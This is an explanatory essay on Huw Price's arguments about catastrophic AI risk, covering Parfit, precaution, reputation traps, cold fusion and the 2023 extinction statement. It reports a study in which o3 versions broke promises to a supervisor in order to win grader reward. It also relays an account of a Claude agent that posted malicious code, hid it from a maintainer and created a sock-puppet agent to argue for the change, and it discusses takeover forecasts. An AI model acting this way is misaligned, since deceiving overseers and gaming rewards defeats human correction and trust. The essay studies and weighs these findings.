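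The Midas story is arguably a poor description of today's language models, which are good at working out what people mean. A machine clever enough to run a city would presumably know that the mayor did not want the residents dead. But a model can understand what its developers want and still do something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each answer and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it believes the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

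Højmark and colleagues separated the two by giving copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and another on documents with these preferences reversed. They didn't state the preferences in the prompt because the model might not believe them or might recognise a test. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

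A version from early in o3's training broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning before doing what it believed the grader rewarded.

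These results support Price's worry about goals, but the problem differs from Midas's. Midas got exactly what he asked for, whereas o3's developers could have described what they wanted perfectly and still ended up with a model that pursued a high score. However, the training run included no safety training, so these were not the models OpenAI released, and breaking a promise in a coding exercise is far less serious than taking over a city. The study gives less reason to be confident that people can reliably give machines the goals they intend, but it doesn't show how much power such machines will have.

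### A rough estimate of the risk

Price gave figures only when the Templeton interviewer asked him how big the risk was. The published transcript has no date, but the interview probably took place in late 2017. Price mentions that London's authorities had just given Uber "a very big nudge", presumably their decision in September 2017 not to renew its licence, and he refers to the recent death of the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who died in January 2017.

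Price thought synthetic biology and AI each posed a "certainly non negligible" risk this century, which he guessed was between 0 and 10 per cent. He added that he was a philosopher, not an expert, and that most of his estimate came from talking to people who knew a lot more. The range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, and its lower end seems inconsistent with "non negligible". AI has also become far more capable since then, so he might give different figures today.

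The two technologies differ despite the shared range. Price thought the risk of an engineered pandemic was quite high, but he expected most such pandemics to kill millions without threatening civilisation or the species. For an existential risk, he had to imagine something worse, such as a virus that attacked every species of grass, including those that provide much of our food. AI was the danger that worried him most for his grandchildren.

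Price's argument does not depend on a precise estimate of the risk. If the chance of extinction from AI this century is 1 per cent, which is well inside his range, then with about eight billion people alive the expected number of deaths is eighty million. That is more than enough to justify some research, and Price thought even this count left out most of what was at stake.

### What extinction adds

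Here Price drew on Parfit's argument that a disease that kills 100 per cent of the population is much worse than one that kills 98 per cent. As Price tells it, killing the last 2 per cent also wipes out the future, which might have contained many billions of people, so those who think the difference is very small are wrong.

Parfit's own example, at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth could remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation had existed for only a few thousand. Price changed the cause of the disaster and one of the numbers, but neither change affects the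 argument. Quoting from memory, he also left out the comparison with peace, which Parfit needed to show that people rank the differences wrongly.

The argument depends on counting it as a loss when people who might have lived never exist. Many philosophers reject this because they think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. They can still think extinction terrible because of what it does to people now alive. In the same set of interviews, Catherine Rhodes, then CSER's academic project manager, said she was motivated partly by the suffering that such a disaster would cause to billions of people, even if humanity survived.

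Parfit's argument also only partly fits Price's definition of existential risk. In the interview, Price included disasters that would send the survivors back to the dark ages. If their descendants could rebuild, humanity would still have most of its future, and by Parfit's reasoning the disaster would be comparable to a war that killed 99 per cent of people. AI raises a further difficulty, because machines might succeed us. If their lives were worth living, human extinction would not necessarily end everything Parfit valued.

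Price encouraged people at CSER to study existential and merely catastrophic risks together, because the questions about them are very similar. He used Parfit's argument for distinguishing the two to explain why somebody should keep the worst cases in view, but he did not want researchers to divide their work that way.

### The seat belt

Price ended the 2013 essay with a comparison he credited to Tallinn. Most of us agree that wearing a seat belt makes sense, even though a crash is unlikely and the belt might not help, or might occasionally make an injury worse. The comparison shows that a precaution can be reasonable when the danger is improbable and the benefit uncertain. Price later summed up a related rule as "big bang, low bar". He also noticed that people leave their belts off in taxis for reasons unrelated to the odds, such as wanting to seem cool or, among some English people, not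 wanting to hurt the driver's feelings.

A precaution is worth taking when the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs its drawbacks. The drawbacks of wearing a seat belt are so small that hardly anyone bothers to estimate the harm it prevents. The same is roughly true of a research centre with a few dozen staff, but not of halting or greatly slowing the development of AI, which would delay the medical advances that Price himself looked forward to. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Anyone who wants such measures needs an argument about their drawbacks, which the seat belt comparison does not provide.

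The comparison also assumes that we already have a seat belt. Engineers can study thousands of crashes to find out whether seat belts save lives, but researchers have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from. Research into AI risk is more like designing a seat belt than wearing one, and some designs may not work. Price claimed only that gifted people working together might "shift some probability from the bad side to the good".

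He then stretched the image, writing that the vehicle is in the hands of a large and poorly organised committee, short-sighted if not reckless, with all the children in the back. That is a good reason to buckle them up, but also to improve the driving, which may cost a great deal more. Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is more like the seat belt than like slowing the car down, since a belt protects passengers after something has gone wrong. It would be of limited use against extinction, the case Price feared most, because nobody recovers from that. It could help only by stopping a smaller disaster from growing into extinction.

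## The responsibility to warn and to listen to warnings

Price's seat belt comparison is about what is sensible, but he later made the stronger claim that people with influence over public debate behave irresponsibly when they dismiss a possible catastrophe without good grounds. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) starts from the safety rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price thought people forgot this rule because it had no catchphrase, unlike "correlation is not causation", so he offered his title as one.

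Price took the moral part of the argument from Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, who says we hold people responsible for considering what will happen if they are wrong. An emergency room that sends home a patient with a heart attack has made a false negative error, meaning that it has dismissed a real danger. Emergency rooms try hard to avoid this, so they accept many false positives, patients whose hearts turn out to be fine. Criminal courts do the opposite, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The chance of error may be the same in both places, but the consequences differ. Douglas considered excusing scientists from thinking about the consequences of their errors, but decided that they should meet the same standards as everyone else.

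Wrongly dismissing an existential risk would be about as harmful as an error can be. Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss such a risk, much as it does on the prosecution in a criminal trial.

Douglas's principle could support three duties: to warn others of a danger, to investigate a warning, and not to dismiss one without grounds. Price argues mainly for the duty not to dismiss. He also wants scientists to investigate unlikely dangers and institutions to make that easier. He says much less about a duty to warn. He describes delivering unwelcome news as the job of safety experts, but blames only the people who ignore them. The principle would apply to silence too, since an engineer who keeps quiet about a fault has also failed to consider the consequences of being wrong.

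### The engineers and the editors

Price's main example of an ignored warning concerns the space shuttle Challenger. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the elastic O-ring seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Six months before the launch, he warned in a memo that the seals could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that the launch should be delayed. Thiokol's managers agreed at first. Then a NASA official said he was "appalled", and the managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle exploded the next day, killing all seven people on board.

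The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA's management put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers he surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. Price draws from the case the rule of thumb that we should listen to the experts, so far as we can tell who they are. He adds that we shouldn't doubt them because we dislike their message, and that we should expect people with other interests at stake to attack them.

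Challenger is a persuasive example partly because we know how it ended. Launches that went ahead safely over an engineer's objections don't become famous, so the case doesn't show how often such warnings are right. Price points out two differences from AI. Boisjoly's team had designed the part they were worried about, whereas artificial general intelligence was "not launching tomorrow". NASA also had people with the authority to act on the warning, and AI had no comparable institutions in 2023. Price thought that until such institutions existed, the responsibility fell on anyone able to influence the discussion, including the journal Nature.

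That June, Nature had published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price quotes the editors as arguing that AI was already causing problems that called for serious discussion and action, and that talk of extinction drew attention away from them like "a magician's sleight of hand". They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had responded to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings that May by also urging people to focus on the problems of today.

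Price called the editorial's dismissiveness "little short of reckless". Leading researchers such as Stuart Russell took the danger seriously, and Nature could not have assembled enough expertise to rule it out. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) had first criticised the editorial in July, and Nature published a letter from the pair in October.

Price seems right about the editorial's wording. It contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks", which implies that the danger is not real, a claim that needs strong grounds. He is less convincing about the technology companies, because he treats the editorial's point about them as an attack on scientists' motives. If talk of all-powerful machines attracts investment and weakens regulation, it does harm even when the speaker is sincere.

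### How low the bar is

Price took his standard of safety from airlines. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, so roughly one flight in 10 million goes badly wrong. He suggested this figure as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from AI that threatens the species.

The limit has to be this strict because so many people are at risk. By the engineers' estimate, a shuttle launch exposed seven people to a 1 in 100 risk of death, or 0.07 expected deaths. A 1 in 10 million risk to eight billion people comes to 800 expected deaths, more than 11,000 times as many. The airline comparison is still loose, because its figure is for a single flight and Price does not say whether his limit applies to each new AI system, each year or AI as a whole.

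Price also moves within a few sentences from the risk we should accept to the risk we should take seriously, and these need different thresholds. Suppose a danger has probability *p* and would do harm *L*, and a precaution costs *c* and would remove a fraction *r* of the danger. On average the precaution is worth its cost if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*, so *p* must exceed *c* divided by *r* × *L*. Greater potential harm lowers this threshold, as Price says, but a more expensive precaution raises it. That is why the seat belt comparison supports research more readily than a halt to AI development, much as emergency rooms examine nearly everyone with chest pain but operate on only some of them.

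The difference matters because even a 1 per cent risk, near the bottom of Price's earlier estimate for AI, is 100,000 times his limit. Taken literally, the limit would forbid anyone from building such AI until they had shown it was as safe as a passenger flight. Price instead recommended that experts of many kinds work together on AI's risks and benefits, and the low bar is enough to justify that.

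### The reputation trap

Scientists may fail to investigate a danger because they are afraid of being seen to take it seriously. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, calls a subject a reputation trap when it is so discredited that anyone who examines it with an open mind is discredited too. Other scientists keep away, and nobody listens to those who do study it, however good their evidence. Price accepts that such traps are usually useful, because most fringe ideas are wrong and scientists have limited time. But some are right, such as Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's finding that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, which was ridiculed before it won them a Nobel Prize. Patients presumably waited longer for good treatment because of that ridicule, and a similar delay in recognizing a route to a new pandemic could kill millions of people.

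CSER's founders had this problem in mind from the start. In an early conversation, Price told Rees that people regarded some of the issues they wanted to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project was important. They decided that the centre could be a "reputational counterweight", using the reputations of Cambridge and the centre's distinguished supporters to make neglected dangers respectable enough to study. Researchers could then work out which dangers needed attention and which they could safely ignore. In 2017 the centre held a workshop on the subject, with Douglas among the speakers, and invited "mavericks" from fields such as nanotechnology risk, geoengineering and cold fusion.

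### Cold fusion as a test

Price thought cold fusion deserved a second look. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that palladium loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, gave off more heat than chemistry could explain, and they attributed the heat to nuclear fusion at close to room temperature. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the result failed, and within about a year most scientists considered the matter closed. Price thought the stakes were too high to close it. He wrote that for hungry sailors, missing an island can be as deadly as hitting an iceberg. He argued that investigating cold fusion would cost little, and that a new source of clean energy would be enormously valuable.

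In an essay for Aeon in December 2015, Price went well beyond asking for a second look at cold fusion. An Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, claimed to have a reactor that produced commercially useful heat, and Price had made a bet with a physicist friend, for a dinner, whose outcome might depend on it. Two favourable reports from Swedish and Italian physicists, a US patent, and news of a one-megawatt version on trial in Florida encouraged him. Price allowed that fraud or a persistent measurement error was still possible. But he wrote that "the horse is already in the process of bolting", and he suspected that cold fusion would soon be mainstream.

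The Florida trial ended in 2016 with a glowing report from the expert appointed to validate it. Rossi's backer, Industrial Heat, did not believe the report and refused to pay an $89 million success fee. Rossi sued, then settled. Price attended a demonstration in Stockholm in November 2017 and was unimpressed. By 2019 he had conceded that Rossi had not made a convincing case and that there was evidence of dishonesty.

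Price had meanwhile become hopeful about Brillouin Energy, a Californian company. In March 2019 he thought it much more likely than not that its device produced substantial excess heat. He had bet several critics that Rossi or Brillouin would produce fairly convincing evidence within three years, and a panel of three physicists ruled against him that summer. In 2022 he was at least 80 per cent confident in the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company. He reasoned that the claims had to be true, badly mistaken or dishonest, and that the last two were unlikely. A Japanese business website had reported that boilers using the technology would go on sale in 2023. That year Price still described a plan to develop prototypes.

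Google, it turned out, had been funding a search at several universities since about 2014, for reasons much like Price's. The programme cost around $10 million. Its researchers reported in Nature in 2019 that they had found no evidence of the effect, although they had not been able to create the conditions that supporters consider most promising. They also developed better instruments for measuring heat. Price calls the scientific results "mainly negative" but the reputational ones "immediate and strongly positive", because the European Union and the US Department of Energy have since funded work in the field.

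In 2022 Price thought that research on cold fusion would slowly become mainstream, though he stressed that growing interest did not mean the effect was real, let alone useful. He also thought that many critics had behaved badly whether or not it was real, just as a reckless driver is guilty even if nobody gets hurt. He later accused Nature of something like "reckless endangerment" for its hostile coverage in 1989 and 1990.

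The comparison with reckless driving works only if the chance of a serious mistake was high enough when the critics spoke, and they denied that it was. Price set the threshold for serious attention at 5 per cent, which he considered generous to the critics. To support his case, he cited a 2004 review for the Department of Energy, in which one of eighteen experts was completely convinced and a third were at least somewhat convinced. If every reviewer's opinion counts equally, one convinced reviewer in eighteen is enough to exceed 5 per cent. But by that method, almost any idea with a few qualified supporters would meet the threshold.

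Price still has a good case for the second look. Suppose cold fusion would be worth a trillion dollars, and a $10 million programme had a one in ten chance of finding it if it existed. The programme would be worth its cost even if the chance that cold fusion exists were 1 in 10,000, so even a firm sceptic could have supported it. Price has been much less reliable in judging the odds. He was too hopeful about Rossi, and the panel did not share his confidence in Brillouin. A counterweight like CSER needs people who are good at deciding which subjects to drop as well as people willing to take them up.

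### Too many dangers and too many alarms

The arithmetic that supports a second look at cold fusion would also support a second look at many other ideas. Anyone can describe a catastrophe, and nobody can reliably tell whether an event that has never happened has a 1 in 10,000 chance or a 1 in 10 million chance. Price saw this problem in 2015, when he asked whether science could avoid harmful reputation traps "without opening the floodgates" and admitted that he wasn't sure.

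His later answer was to weigh expertise. This keeps out most invented dangers, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. Price acknowledges major figures on both sides of the AI debate, and asks us to be sceptical of the dismissive ones even when they are experts. His account of reputation traps also gives us a reason to distrust the mainstream's view of who the experts are. On cold fusion, he advised his sceptical friends to watch peers who were "closer to the action". But people who spend years on a discredited subject mostly believe in it already, and something similar may be true of those who choose careers in AI risk. Prior belief is a less likely explanation for the warnings of someone like Hinton, who spent decades building the technology before he began to warn about it.

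False alarms do harm too. Price wrote that a false positive about cold fusion would do very little harm, but a false alarm that stopped AI could lose us a great benefit, and by his own reasoning about islands and icebergs, that can also be a disaster. If AI could prevent a terrible pandemic, there would be a big bang on both sides, and the slogan would not help us choose which to avoid. Repeated false alarms would also make people less willing to listen to the next warning. CSER is especially vulnerable to this because it depends on its reputation, which would suffer if the dangers it warned about kept turning out to be imaginary.

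### The extinction statement and present harms

Price has issued a warning himself as well as asking others to listen. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Price signed it, as did Rees, Tallinn, Stuart Russell, Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Like the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, it relied on the authority of its signatories. It gave no probability or evidence. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed. He also wanted society to deal with immediate problems such as misinformation.

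Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied the same day that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. If the signatories thought that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres. If they thought the danger was further off, as the three suspected, then existing harms should come first. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan also expected that people misusing AI could cause any given disaster long before a rogue machine could. They distrusted companies that proposed rules likely to entrench their own power.

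Price's answer to this kind of objection is that we should care about both near and distant risks. Rules for AI will have to cover both, and decisions made now may limit the choices available later. He thought that splitting researchers into separate camps would waste scarce time and money. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME, Brauner and Chan made the related argument that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

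This is a good answer to Nature's editors, who wanted the talk of doomsday to stop. It is a weaker answer to Lazar and colleagues, who accept the precautionary principle and want extreme risks to be part of the discussion without dominating it. They disagree with the signatories about how much attention those risks should get. "Big bang, low bar" can show that a danger deserves some attention, but not how much when other problems need the same money and legislators' time.

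### The Toronto warnings of 2026

The argument from urgency assumed that runaway AI was some way off, and some prominent researchers no longer believe that. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano helped to invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), by "takeover" he meant that AI systems with their own goals would run the world, and a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

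Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's estimate for the coming year alone. A risk that high would merit study even under a strict standard for which risks to study. Christiano also asked for much more than study, saying of the AI labs' work on algorithms that "they should stop that right now". A 10 per cent chance of takeover could justify even a very expensive precaution, so the argument is now about whether his estimate is right.

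As evidence, Christiano described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and argue that the change was reasonable. Hinton told the same audience that he and his colleagues had spent their careers assuming that smarter neural networks would be good. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it.

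These people are worth listening to by Price's rules of thumb. They helped to create the technology they are warning about, so the comparison with Boisjoly fits them better than it fitted most of the scientists Price was defending in 2023. But Boisjoly's team had data on how their seals behaved in the cold, whereas Christiano's 10 per cent is a personal judgement. The test he described shows that an agent can deceive people in pursuit of a goal, but not that it could take over the world. The warning is a strong reason to investigate quickly, but showing that the labs should stop would take further argument.
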